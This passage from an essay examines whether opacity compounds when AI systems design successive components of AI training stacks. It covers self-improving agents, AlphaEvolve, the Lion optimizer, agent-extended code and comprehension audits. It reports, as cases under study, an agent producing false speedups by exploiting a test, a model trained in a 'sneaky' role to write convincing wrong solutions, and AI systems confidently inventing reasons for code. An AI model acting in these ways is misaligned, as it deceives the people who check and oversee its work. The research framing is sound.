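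The first version of the inner agent had produced many false speedups on the graphics-processor tasks. Weco countered this sort of cheating by hiding the scores that decided which versions to keep. It also set a fixed computing budget for each test and tested many kinds of task. These precautions should keep out many parts that only exploit a flaw in the test, leaving people fewer parts to explain. But they can't show why the surviving parts work.

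The seven versions form a lineage, but the outer agent that designed them was not part of it. When Weco put an improved version in the outer role, it reached good results faster, but its best result was no better. The company therefore claims only Level 1 on its own scale from 0 to 3, which means that automated improvement has become more cost-effective than improvement by engineers. Level 2 would require each improved agent to be better at making further improvements. If that happened, the designers' methods would change from one generation to the next, and people would find it harder to apply what they had learned from the previous generation's designs.

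AlphaEvolve (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses Gemini, a leading model family, to propose changes to a program. Automatic tests score the changes, and an evolutionary procedure selects which ones to develop further. The system made an important matrix-multiplication routine in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened the whole training process by about 1%, so the routine must have taken up roughly 5% of the training time. AlphaEvolve therefore improved the training of the models that power it, though the report covers only one round of this process.

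A component like a new matrix-multiplication routine adds little to compounding opacity, even if nobody understands why it is fast. Anyone can check its answers against the old routine's, and designers who build on it only need those answers to be correct. There is no comparable standard for checking a learning-rate schedule.

### Layers added during training

The agents in these examples changed a program and then ran it. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an experiment from November 2026 in which an agent changed a network while it was still learning. The agent reads the network's internal state, diagnoses what the network is failing to learn, and changes the data, the training goal, the rule for updating weights or the architecture. It can write a small program and insert it into the network as a new layer, which the company calls a *code layer*.

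One experiment used CLRS-Text, a set of problems that ask a model to carry out classical algorithms. A transformer trained on problems of certain sizes could solve problems of those sizes but failed on sizes in between, even after twice as much training. Adding code layers raised its accuracy on the in-between sizes from 33% to 79%. In another experiment, the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted as the agent on itself. A code layer that read the model's internal state raised its score from 64% to 71% on problems from two mathematics competitions.

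doubleAI describes many of the layers as "alien". One of them calculates gradients of the network's internal representations while the network is producing an answer, and uses them to correct itself. Gradients are the slopes that normally guide training. Even so, a code layer may be easier to understand than the weights that would otherwise do its work. A program applies the same rule to every input, so someone who reads it can work out what it will do with a problem size that nobody has tried.

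One reason the new network is harder to explain is that the agent relied partly on a tool it had invented to decide where help was needed. This tool, the *phantom gradient*, measures demands that the network isn't meeting. A person has to understand it before they can judge the agent's reasons. The company gives the tool a clear purpose, so an explanation may be able to stop at that purpose.

The other feature is more troubling. doubleAI compared layers added during training with the same layers present from the beginning, and found that the timing mattered. To explain a layer's effect, a researcher therefore needs to know both its code and what the network had already learned when the layer was added. Of all these systems, this one comes closest to the compounding hypothesis, because explaining it requires the history of the stack. The laboratory can still replay that history if it stores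 copies of the network from throughout training.

### Agents that extend their own code

The lineages above each happened once or a few times. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a controlled study of what happens to ordinary programs when agents keep extending them. It has 36 programming problems, divided into a total of 196 stages. At each stage the agent gets a new requirement and the program from the previous stage, but no memory of the earlier conversation. This resembles Naur's case of a team that breaks up, except that it happens after every stage and the only documents left are those the agent put in its files.

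In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python code. It must later add support for other programming languages and then a way to search by the structure of the code. If the agent wrote Python-specific rules throughout the first version, it has to rewrite much of the program.

The researchers measured *verbosity*, the share of lines that either duplicate other lines or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. They also measured *structural erosion*, which is high when a program's complexity collects in a few complicated functions. (A function is a named block of code that does one job.) They give each function $f$ a mass of

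$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f)\times\sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}$$

where $CC$, the cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent routes through the function. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a $CC$ above 10.

Suppose a program has one large function with a $CC$ of 20 and 100 lines, which gives it a mass of 200. Ten small functions, each with a $CC$ of 4 and 25 lines, add another 200, so erosion is 0.5. An agent then adds a feature that takes 21 lines and 5 routes. If it puts the feature in the large function, that function's mass rises to $25\times\sqrt{121}=275$ and erosion rises to 0.58. If it writes a separate function, erosion falls to 0.47.

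Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7, and duplication almost doubled. In one case the main function grew from 38 lines to 240, partly because the agent wrote nearly the same pair of branches for each of seven options.

The programs also failed more often. The share of stages that passed the most basic tests fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, while the cost of a stage more than doubled. No model passed every test for any of the 36 problems. The messy code may explain the decline, but later stages may also be harder in themselves. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving agents a clean version of the program before each late stage and seeing whether they did better.

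For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues examined 473 Python projects by human programmers. Average erosion was 0.34 in the human code and 0.68 in the agents' code, while verbosity was 0.19 in the human code and 0.44 in the agents'. Erosion also rose over time in 53% of the human projects, so this isn't unique to AI. Erosion rose about five times as fast per step in the agents' programs, but that ratio is rough because a step in an established project may be much larger or smaller than a stage in the experiment.

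Some results point the other way. When the researchers told agents which bad habits to avoid, GPT 5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, which is below the human average, and GPT 5.4's code improved from the first stage to the last. But with these instructions GPT 5.5 also passed every test in fewer stages, 9.2% instead of 14.8%. The other models' code started cleaner but still got worse. Newer models didn't consistently write tidier code. Without the instructions, GPT 5.4 and 5.5 had the lowest erosion in the study, but erosion rose from 0.70 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 with Opus 4.7.

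These measures describe technical debt better than they describe opacity. Seven nearly identical pairs of branches are tedious to maintain, but any programmer can see what they do and why they are there. The programs also have a specification, so a reader knows what each part is meant to do. An AI-designed training recipe could score perfectly on both measures and still contain 20 settings that nobody can justify.

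### Measuring understanding along a lineage

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) offers a way to think about the missing measurement. Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, defines a system's *grasp* of a task as how well it can perform with different amounts of work, given a fixed amount of outside information. A system with little grasp can still succeed by brute effort, which he calls *grind*. He points out that a machine's success improves human grasp only if people gain ideas or methods that reduce their work on related problems.

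For a lineage, this suggests timing the earlier test in which an engineer predicts the results of recorded experiments. Experimenters would measure how many hours the engineer needs to reach a given accuracy, first with an early version and then with later ones. If the hours per component stay the same as the stack grows, opacity isn't compounding. Rising hours could mean that it is, but the later changes might also just be harder ideas. To distinguish the two, the experimenters would need a comparison group in which an agent found the same number of changes separately, each on the original system.

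The existing lineages are short for testing whether opacity compounds. AIDE² kept seven versions, the Darwin Gödel Machine could have had at most about 41 in a line, and AlphaEvolve's improvement to Gemini is a single step. The yeast experiment that revealed entrenchment ran for 500 generations, but only three of the gene deletions showed it clearly. A few AI generations without obvious trouble are therefore weak evidence that later generations won't have any. The longest AI-made stacks are probably inside the large laboratories, which publish how much code AI writes but not which components of their models came from AI or how many of those anyone can explain.

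Outsiders could still study nanochat. If only individual changes and pairs of changes affect the result, 211 training runs would be enough to measure how its 20 or so AI-made changes interact. At 1.8 hours each, the runs would take about 16 days on one machine with eight processors, or 80 days if each were repeated five times to average out noise. Runs on the smaller model the agent used to find the changes would be faster.

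## Whether an explanation can be recovered afterwards

Measuring how nanochat's changes interact would not explain why they work. Someone would still have to find that out, perhaps after other designers had already built on them. *Recovery* means producing a tested explanation of a component already in use. A tested explanation has to predict what will happen when someone changes the component, removes it or moves it to a new setting, and the prediction has to be one that could turn out wrong. "Removing it will lower the score" is too easy a prediction, because it is true of almost any part of a tuned system. By this standard, batch normalization had no tested explanation for its first three years.

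### A faster algorithm for 3SUM

Recovery is easiest when a component comes with a proof. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps, and decades of work had not lowered the exponent. Nor had anyone lowered the exponent for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, which took close to $n^3$ steps. In 2026 an employee gave an internal Anthropic model a question in cryptography, and the model found an algorithm that lowers both exponents, with no human help during the session.

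Anthropic showed the algorithm to two specialists in September. By October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) had simplified and strengthened it and explained how it works. The central step multiplies an $N \times D$ table of numbers by a $D \times N$ one, where $D$ is much smaller than $N$ and only some entries of the result are needed. When $N^2/\sqrt{D}$ entries are needed, calculating them one at a time takes about $N^2\sqrt{D}$ operations, calculating the entire result takes about $N^2$, and the new algorithm takes about $N^2/D^{0.063}$. It starts from a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and leaves out every operation that contributes only to unneeded entries.

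The trick works because the formula at the core of Coppersmith's method is unusually sparse. The two specialists had tried the same idea before with other formulas and failed. They can also say that the algorithm stops helping roughly when $D$ exceeds $N^{0.12}$, but they don't know whether some other formula could go further. Still, in about a month people had reached the third grade of explanation and much of the fourth.

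Recovery was easier here because a proof includes the conditions under which its result holds, which a training recipe never does. There was also only one new AI-made component, built on human-made ones that other researchers had already proved correct.

But a proof doesn't guarantee understanding. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) points out that for centuries mathematicians have used proof as a stand-in for understanding, because they rarely had one without the other. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) describes a 166-page machine-made proof that nobody is known to have read in full. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) separates verified findings from understood ones, and proposes that papers state whether any human can explain why an AI-found result holds. It accepts that researchers may put off understanding when a faster result would save many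 lives, but argues that they should make that decision openly.

### The Lion optimizer

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes using software to evolve an optimizer. Starting from AdamW, the software repeatedly inserted, deleted or altered one statement of the program, favouring versions that trained small networks well. Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. By the end, about 70% of the statements in the programs had no effect on the result, and the software could remove these automatically.

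The program that remained was still peculiar. It took the arcsine of the gradient (the slope of the error), and it calculated a hyperbolic cosine that the next step overwrote. It also kept a running average $v$ of past gradients in a roundabout way. With $g$ for the current gradient and the constants rounded, it computed

$$m = 0.1g + 0.9v, \qquad v \leftarrow -0.1g + 1.1m$$

A weight of 1.1 makes no sense in an average. But substituting the first equation into the second gives

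$$v \leftarrow 0.01g + 0.99v$$

which is an ordinary running average with a long memory. The 1.1 is a finely tuned number whose purpose depends on another number, the kind that can make explanations of a stack grow long. Here one line of algebra dealt with it. The rounding did alter the algorithm slightly, since the original constants, 0.899 and 1.109, give 0.997 instead of 0.99 and so a memory about three times as long.

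The researchers removed the arcsine and saw no loss of quality. They also noticed that three other statements only extracted the sign of a number. The result was Lion:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\big(\mathrm{sign}(0.9m + 0.1g) + \lambda w\big), \qquad m \leftarrow 0.99m + 0.01g$$

Here $w$ is a weight, $m$ is now the running average, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the amount of weight decay. The optimizer was now readable, but nobody had shown what problem it solves.

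Chen, Liu and colleagues answered that question in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, As Lyapunov Predicts*. The sign term pushes each weight up or down by exactly $\eta$, however large the gradient is. Weight decay pulls the weight back towards zero by $\eta\lambda|w|$. Once $|w|$ exceeds $1/\lambda$, the pull is stronger than the push, so the weight shrinks. Lion therefore searches for the lowest error among networks whose weights all lie between $-1/\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$.

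This explanation makes predictions that could easily have been wrong. With $\lambda = 10$, every weight should end up between −0.1 and 0.1, and in an image network this happened within about 200 steps. With $\lambda = 20$ the weights settled between −0.05 and 0.05, and with no decay they kept growing. The final error should also stay the same as $\lambda$ increases until the limits on the weights exclude the best solution, and the researchers did find such a threshold. Weight decay therefore has a different role in Lion than in networks with batch normalization.

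It is less clear why Lion often beats AdamW. In *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on the occasional very large errors in gradients during language training. Because Lion uses only the gradient's sign, a gradient a thousand times too large moves a weight no further than an ordinary one. They prove that Lion still converges under such noise, and their explanation fits reports that Lion's advantage shrinks on images, where the noise is milder. It fits the original experiments less well, because Lion raised image classification accuracy by up to 2 points but made no difference to perplexity on the largest language data set. Yu and colleagues agree that a complete explanation is still missing.

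Researchers' partial explanation of Lion, a machine-made optimizer, now also covers part of Muon, a human-made one. In *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, Chen, Li and Liu showed that the two belong to the same mathematical family. When combined with weight decay, Muon limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix, much as Lion limits each weight. If explanations often carry over like this, components could get easier to explain as explanations accumulate.

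Lion is a stack only one component deep. The search that produced it went through a long series of mutations, but nobody had built anything on the discarded statements, so the researchers could delete them freely.

### Mechanisms inside learned optimizers

Some machine-made optimizers have no formula to simplify. In a *learned optimizer*, a small neural network reads the gradient and outputs the change to each weight. *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues, 2020) describes four of them, each trained on a different small task, ranging from linear regression to recognizing handwritten digits. All four beat three carefully tuned standard optimizers. At first, even the second grade of explanation was missing, because nobody could write down in a useful form what the networks computed.

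The researchers first froze a learned optimizer's memory and plotted the optimizer's output against the gradient. In plain gradient descent this plot is a straight line. In the learned optimizers it flattened at both ends, which limited the effect of very large gradients. Engineers had already invented this technique, called gradient clipping.

They then looked for states in which the memory would stay constant if the gradient did. Near such a state, simple equations describe the memory well. It splits into separate quantities $v_j$, each of which follows

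$$v_j \leftarrow \beta_j v_j + \alpha_j g + \text{constant}$$

This is the formula for *momentum*, a standard method that carries over part of each step into the next. In some of the learned optimizers, the $\beta$ measured inside the network exactly matched the best value for ordinary momentum on that task, and the two optimizers performed equally well. The match is strong evidence because the two values came from separate procedures.

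The networks had also learned to follow learning-rate schedules and to take smaller steps when gradients were large. The mechanism behind the smaller steps was new to the researchers. One network used different learning rates for different layers, but the researchers warn that they found only a correlation. They also say they don't fully understand how the mechanisms fit together. For future work, they suggest writing a short optimizer that contains only the listed mechanisms and testing whether it performs as well as the networks do.

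Most of the mechanisms they found were already familiar, so they knew what to look for, as with momentum and clipping. A mechanism with no human counterpart would be harder to spot. It may still be possible, since *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports extracting an explicit algorithm from a model trained on a combinatorics problem. Both cases involved a single component that nobody had built another component on.

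Explanations are much easier to recover from readable code. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) notes that a compact rule like Lion is easier to analyse and to compare with hand-designed methods than a large learned network. A laboratory that wants explanations later can therefore require its AI designers to deliver programs.

### A circuit that used the physics of its chip

Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) described a circuit he had evolved on a chip that software can rewire. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Software loaded each candidate circuit onto the real chip, scored it and bred new candidates from the better ones. This took thousands of generations, according to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021). The final circuit worked almost perfectly with fewer than 100 of the chip's cells. It had no clock, though a conventional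 design would have needed one.

Some of those cells were not connected to the rest, yet the circuit became less reliable when someone held their outputs constant. It worked less well on another chip of the same model. Heating or cooling the chip shifted the frequencies that the circuit could tell apart.

Investigators later tried to explain the circuit by disabling cells one after another, probing the signals and monitoring the power supply. They found that the circuit becomes inactive within 20 nanoseconds of the input signal going high. The signal stays high for 500 microseconds for the low tone and 50 for the high one, so the circuit is inactive for nearly all of that time. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the signal going low again, the output correctly reflects how long it was high. Some part of the chip must have measured this time while every signal the investigators could observe stayed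 constant. Neither their simulations nor a copy they built from separate chips reproduced this. Their best guess was that an electrical charge slowly built up or drained away somewhere in the silicon.

The investigators explained the rest of the circuit quite well. When the input drops, one group of cells begins to oscillate in a way that depends on how long the input was high. The other cells turn these oscillations into a steady output, and the investigators could simulate that stage. The unconnected cells lie next to the signal paths between the two stages and affect how long the signals take. When the investigators changed these delays in the simulation, the output went wrong in a similar way.

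Thompson's circuit had by far the deepest stack of these cases, and its explanation is the least complete. But the gap is in the earliest layer, and if opacity had compounded, the later layers should have been the hardest to explain. The investigators went back to the first ancestor that responded to the tones at all, and it already oscillated at two different speeds. The machinery for a steady output evolved later. The investigators could not explain the physical effect behind the oscillations, but they could take the oscillations as given and explain what evolution added afterwards.

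During its evolution, the circuit had been tested only with half-second bursts of sound, so it might have gone wrong after hours of use. The investigators' partial explanation let them show that this was very unlikely, because every cycle of the input resets the circuit to the same state. But they couldn't predict how well it would work on a different chip, since that depends on the effect they had failed to identify.

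These cases give little evidence about recovery in a deep stack of training components. Three of them each involve a single new component, and the fourth is a circuit small enough to fit on one page. Researchers are also more likely to publish an explanation they found than one they gave up on, which makes recovery look easier than it is.

### What recovery costs

Laboratories can make recovery easier by running ablations at every generation, before later parts obscure what earlier ones do. If each generation adds one component and the laboratory removes every existing component in turn, 20 generations take $1 + 2 + \dots + 20 = 210$ training runs, compared with 20 for testing only the finished system. For 40 generations the total is 820, so the number of runs grows roughly with the square of the number of generations. *ResearchEVO* (2026) describes an aid that takes less computation, a search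 that tracks changes to a program's logic separately from changes to its structure. People can then attribute each improvement to one or the other, though they still have to find out why the change helped.

A laboratory can also favour short programs. Search systems such as DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve already produce programs, as Lion's search did, and program length is easy to measure. But a strict limit on length could have prevented the discovery of Lion. The search could change only one statement at a time, and useless statements served as intermediate steps towards larger changes. Letting the search produce useless statements and removing them afterwards is safer.

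*Mathematical Informatics* (2026) contains a theorem that most large programs cannot be described by a much shorter algorithm. A program that works on many different networks may still have a shorter description, because it is hardly a typical program. But a short description alone explains little. The definition of SwiGLU, for example, fits on one line but does not explain why SwiGLU works.

Another option is to use *fixed interfaces*, where designers agree on what each module guarantees to the others, so people can explain one module without studying the rest. The 3SUM result shows how well this can work and what drawbacks it can have. Alman and Vassilevska Williams approach 3SUM indirectly, through known *reductions*, which convert one problem into another. Anyone can rely on a reduction by knowing only what it guarantees.

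But each conversion loses some of the improvement. Exact Triangle, one of the intermediate problems, now takes $n^{2.9983}$ steps, a saving of 0.0017 in the exponent. The reduction from shortest routes keeps a third of that saving, so its exponent falls only to about 2.9995. The reduction from 3SUM keeps half, which gives about 1.9992. Alman and Vassilevska Williams mention that bypassing part of the chain would preserve the entire saving for shortest routes. An AI designer that selects by score would take such a bypass every time, and the modules would gradually merge. Training components also seldom come with guarantees as exact as a theorem, so even before any merging, their interfaces would leave out more of what other parts depend on.

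The most demanding option is a *clean rewrite*, in which people use their explanation to build a simpler replacement. This is also one of the best tests of the explanation, because if the replacement works as well as the original, the explanation can't have left out much that matters. Lion, for example, is a rewrite of the program that the search produced. For 3SUM, the specialists replaced the model's reduction with known ones, which made the connection to earlier work clearer.

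Rewrites need scarce experts, and for training components they also need tests that take a lot of computation. The networks that people wanted to train with Lion could take over 10,000 times as much computation as the ones used in the search. Many candidate programs kept improving on the small tasks while getting worse on larger ones. A simplification that looks harmless in a small model therefore has to pass tests at larger scale too.

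### Explanations written by AI systems

If AI designers add components faster than people can explain them, the obvious remedy is to have AI systems write the explanations. Carter calls for systems built to explain findings rather than make them, which would translate AI research for human researchers. There is little direct evidence on how well such systems would explain AI-made designs, and the closest experiments concern school mathematics.

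In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that training a model only to get the right answers made its written solutions harder for people to check. They then trained it in a game against a smaller verifier model that learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Within each round, the larger model was randomly given either a "helpful" role, in which it had to write correct and convincing solutions, or a "sneaky" role, in which it had to write wrong but convincing ones.

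As training went on, people working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. The same training therefore produced both clearer explanations and better deceptions. Training for clarity also reduced accuracy. The model reached about 60% on the test problems, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*.

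In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided most of the legibility tax by using two models. A solver learns only to find correct answers, and a translator rewrites its solutions so that a verifier can check them. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9%. A single model trained in the ordinary prover-verifier game got 22.3%, but it wasn't allowed to reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of the difference.

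This is encouraging for AI design because it suggests that a laboratory could leave its AI designer unchanged and train a separate system to explain the results. But Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. Their translator also had to preserve only the solver's final answer, so it could reach that answer by a different route. That is fine in arithmetic, where any valid route will do, but an explanation of why a component works has to describe what actually happens during training.

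Kirchner and colleagues draw the same distinction. They use "legibility" to mean how easy it is to check whether an answer is correct, regardless of how the model reached it. An engineer who inherits a component already knows that it works but wants to know why.

### What a person can check

People who can't understand the stack may also be unable to tell a true explanation of it from a convincing false one, so using one AI system to explain another's work looks circular. The 3SUM result shows one way to avoid this problem. Claude found the algorithm and also wrote a version of the main results for the proof checker Lean. Lean checks every step mechanically, so people don't have to trust Claude's judgement. They only have to make sure that the formal statement matches the claim.

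No such checker exists for an explanation of a training component, so researchers have to test one with experiments. In the invented chain described earlier, a cap shrinks very large training steps and a filter removes repetitive documents. An AI system might write that the cap "promotes stable and healthy learning", which would fit any result. Or it might write that only repetitive documents trigger the cap, so removing the cap will do damage if the filter is absent but not if it is present. A researcher can run both experiments without understanding the rest of the stack, and either one could prove the explanation wrong.

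The person should choose the experiments, preferably ones the AI system has never seen. Otherwise the system can select tests its explanation will pass, or fit its explanation to results already in the logs. If both answers were equally likely each time, guessing would give five correct yes-or-no predictions about new experiments only once in 32 attempts on average. The best experiments are ones where rival explanations predict different results. For SwiGLU, one such experiment would be to train the ungated network for much longer and see whether it catches up.

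Accurate predictions aren't enough to show that an explanation is right. An AI system with long experience of training runs might forecast the results correctly and attach an explanation that played no part in the forecast. A laboratory can check for this by reusing the prediction test for design records. If engineers who read the explanation predict new experiments better than engineers who didn't, they have learned something true about the component from it. If only the AI system can make the predictions, its forecasts are useful, but people don't understand the component any better.

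This test could also supply a set of known answers to train on, which the mathematics experiments had and AI design lacks. A laboratory could reward an explainer for how well its readers predict the results of experiments. But producing the answers would take a lot of computing time. Kim and Lee used 16,000 problems. If each one required a 1.8-hour run like nanochat's, a single machine with eight processors would need more than three years.

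The experiments can also mislead people, especially if AI agents wrote the software that runs them. A setting that does nothing, like the one in the NanoGPT speedrun, could make a correct explanation look wrong. People need to confirm that each setting does something before they rely on it, and to keep the testing code short enough to read.

Model size is harder to deal with. Laboratories seldom have the resources to remove components from their largest models, so an explanation might pass every test on small models but not hold for the model people use.

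## The argument that stacking makes a difference in kind

The case for compounding opacity comes down to five premises:

1. AI designers keep components that work, whether or not anyone can explain them.
2. They tune later components to earlier ones.
3. This tuning makes the later components harder to explain.
4. Designers add components faster than people explain them.
5. Earlier components become too costly to remove.

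If all five are true, unexplained components accumulate and make one another harder to explain, so opacity compounds. If tuning didn't make explanation harder, unexplained components could still accumulate, but explaining twenty would take only twice as much work as explaining ten. If people explained components as fast as designers added them, unexplained ones wouldn't accumulate. And if old components were easy to remove, designers could discard the ones nobody had managed to explain.

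### How unexplained components get in

Human designers also keep things that work without knowing why, as they did with SwiGLU. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of what programmers write about losing track of their own code, quotes one who calls the loss "a human problem that AI amplifies". That seems right, but the argument requires only that keeping unexplained parts is common, and AI designers make it more common by trying more changes. The agent that tuned nanochat, for example, tried about 700 in two days.

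Even strict proposals don't require laboratories to refuse every component that comes without an explanation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors question AI researchers about their own work, without AI assistance, and block any release that depends on work the researchers can't explain. But it exempts the root causes of a model's behaviour and doesn't require anyone to understand deep learning better than the industry in general does. An engineer who could describe SwiGLU exactly and discuss its test results would probably pass the audit without knowing why gating helps.

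The premise about tuning is harder to assess. Designers nearly always test a new component on the current system, but the component may not depend on anything already there. The effects of the four changes in IMU-1 added up almost perfectly, and most of the strong interactions that researchers have explained fall within small groups of components. But doubleAI found that a layer's effect depended on when the agent had added it. Some components in any long stack will therefore depend on earlier ones, but nobody knows what share.

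### When a layer can stay unexplained

A serious objection to the claim that tuning makes explanation harder is that someone who builds on a layer often needs to know only what it does. For example, knowing what normalization does was enough to explain weight decay in normalized networks while the accepted reason for normalization was still wrong.

In programming, an *abstraction* is a description that hides a layer's workings. The internet's basic delivery system, IP, can lose messages, scramble them or deliver them in the wrong order. Another layer, TCP, checks what has arrived and resends missing pieces. Someone writing an email program can therefore assume that messages arrive intact, without having to think about IP.

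The programmer Joel Spolsky argued in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (Joel on Software, 2002) that all non-trivial abstractions leak to some degree. If someone cuts the cable, TCP can't deliver anything, and if the network is overloaded, messages arrive slowly. Database languages let programmers describe the records they want and leave the method to the database, but some databases answer far faster if the programmer adds a condition that already follows from the others. Spolsky concluded that abstractions "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning", because somebody has to understand what an abstraction hides when it leaks.

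In each of these cases, the abstraction leaks because someone depends on a property that the description leaves out or gets wrong. The usual description of TCP covers the content and order of messages but not their speed. Batch normalization leaked in the same way when designers put dropout before it. It is described as keeping the variance of its outputs steady, but that stopped being true once training ended and dropout was turned off.

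Training components are probably leakier abstractions than network protocols. TCP has a written specification, and a program that relies only on it will usually work. Designers choose a learning rate, which has no specification, for its effect on the final score, and that effect depends on nearly everything else in the system.

Leaks also do more damage when nobody understands the layer underneath. A programmer with a slow query can use a tool to see how the database plans to run it, and can ask the people who wrote the database. If the leak comes from an unexplained training component, the programmer has to do new research to find the cause.

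Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, describe a similar problem in AI-assisted research. They use *verification debt* to mean the checks that people still have to do before they can rely on a result. An unchecked idea does no harm while everyone treats it as provisional. The debt begins when somebody builds on it, and every further step makes the original grounds for the idea harder to reconstruct.

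They expect the pattern of dependence to matter. If each claim rests on one earlier claim, a correction follows a single path. If claims support one another in a mesh, revising one assumption can reopen several claims at once. Their paper is a commentary without measurements, and checking whether a claim is true differs from explaining why a component works. But the distinction between a chain and a mesh also applies to AI systems, where finely tuned numbers that compensate for one another form such a mesh.

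### Drexler's case for opaque components

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler accepted that trained networks are opaque and may stay that way. He argued that people can still know and control a great deal about what a system does by controlling what passes between its components.

A component's outputs won't contain information that was missing from both its training and its inputs. Inference can add only so much, since nobody could work out the text of a Wikipedia article from physics alone. The limit also applies to a whole system, because a component can't pass on information it doesn't have, even in a code nobody can read. Developers also train systems under tight limits on size and computing time, which leaves little room for abilities unrelated to the task. And if developers give a system an efficient outside tool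 for some job, the system doesn't need to learn the job itself, so people can watch when it uses the tool.

This is a good answer to the claim that opaque parts make a system uncontrollable, but a weaker answer to the claim that opacity compounds, because his methods show what a system can do without explaining why its design works. Someone who relied on them might know exactly what information reaches a translation system and still not know when its optimizer will fail.

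His boundaries are also hard to draw around design choices. A vision module has inputs and outputs that engineers can restrict, but an optimizer adjusts every weight in the network. Changing the learning rate can alter which data filter works best, even though the learning rate passes no information to the filter.

His expectation that a system would reliably lack abilities far from its task, such as theorem-proving in a vision system, has also held up poorly. Developers have since moved towards general models, and one set of weights can now translate, write software, interpret images and prove theorems. His argument still applies to narrow components, which laboratories could choose to build.

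Drexler acknowledged that some combinations of stable components might behave unexpectedly. He expected developers to learn which architectures cause this and avoid them. That would help only with combinations somebody has already tried.

His most useful idea for AI-designed stacks is to test components separately before reusing them. A laboratory could let an AI designer alter one group of components while holding the rest fixed, then require the new version to work with several versions of the neighbouring components. The system would lose some performance but have fewer accidental dependences to explain later.

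### Dividing the knowledge among people

No one understands an entire telephone network. One engineer knows the switches, another the radio links and a third the software that connects them. A modern processor is similar, with specialists in logic design, physical layout and manufacturing. If people can run such systems without anyone understanding the whole, it may not matter that no one understands a whole AI system.

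*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* answers that when people rely on an expert, someone in the community still understands the subject, and others can question that person. If no human understands an AI system's output, there is nobody to question. A group can understand something that no single member fully grasps, but only if its members together understand all the parts.

The same paper compares this with the proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer that checked more cases than any person could. Mathematicians argued about whether this counted as a proof, but came to accept it, partly because people had devised the overall strategy and understood the program that did the checking. An AI-made component, by contrast, may come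 with no strategy that any person knows.

Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, adds that organizations have developed ways of relying on people that they lack for software agents. A colleague who approves a change can be held responsible for it. Meetings and audits run at a pace that suits human output. Outsiders can manipulate an AI agent by planting text in the documents it reads, whereas manipulating a colleague takes more work. Colleagues say when they don't know something, while AI systems sound about equally fluent whether or not they have good grounds for what they say.

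The difference in pace and AI systems' failure to say "I don't know" matter most here. Dividing knowledge works only if people can find out which pieces are missing. A programmer quoted in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* warns that an AI system asked about a piece of code may confidently make up a reason for it, which hides the gap.

A comprehension audit would look for such gaps. Bodkin and colleagues require that at least one contributor can answer the auditors' questions about each important aspect of a piece of work, though no one person has to understand all of it. They suggest that when an expert leaves, the people who extend an important system should have about two months to learn what the expert knew. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of catching at least one. Nobody has tried the scheme at a leading laboratory. Because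 it exempts root causes, it would mostly find code that nobody has understood rather than methods that nobody can explain.

People can often work around one component that nobody understands, as doctors do when they prescribe metformin without fully knowing how it works. The danger is greater when two such components depend on each other, because nobody can use knowledge of one to investigate the other.

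The number of such pairs grows faster than the number of unknown layers. In a stack of twenty layers where each layer interacts only with its neighbours, if each layer independently has a 10% chance of being unknown, there will be on average 0.19 neighbouring pairs in which both layers are unknown. If the chance is 50%, the average is 4.75, so five times as many unknown layers produce 25 times as many unknown pairs. Divided knowledge can therefore work well with a few gaps and badly with many, even if each gap is no worse than those engineers have always lived with.

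### Whether people can keep up or clear out

There is fairly good evidence that AI output is outpacing human attention. Bodkin and colleagues examined code changes in public AI projects from 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for code with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other code. Very roughly, reviewers wrote as many comments as before but spread them over nearly three times as much code.

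Mathematics has the same problem. Celik and Al-Hashimi report that OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written manuscripts, on 372 families of problems, while mathematicians were still working through a long one from a month earlier.

This evidence doesn't measure how quickly designers add unexplained training components or how quickly people explain them. Review comments are a poor proxy for explanations. Comments also fell on code without detected AI use, which suggests that something besides AI authorship contributed to the fall, though some of that code probably came from AI too.

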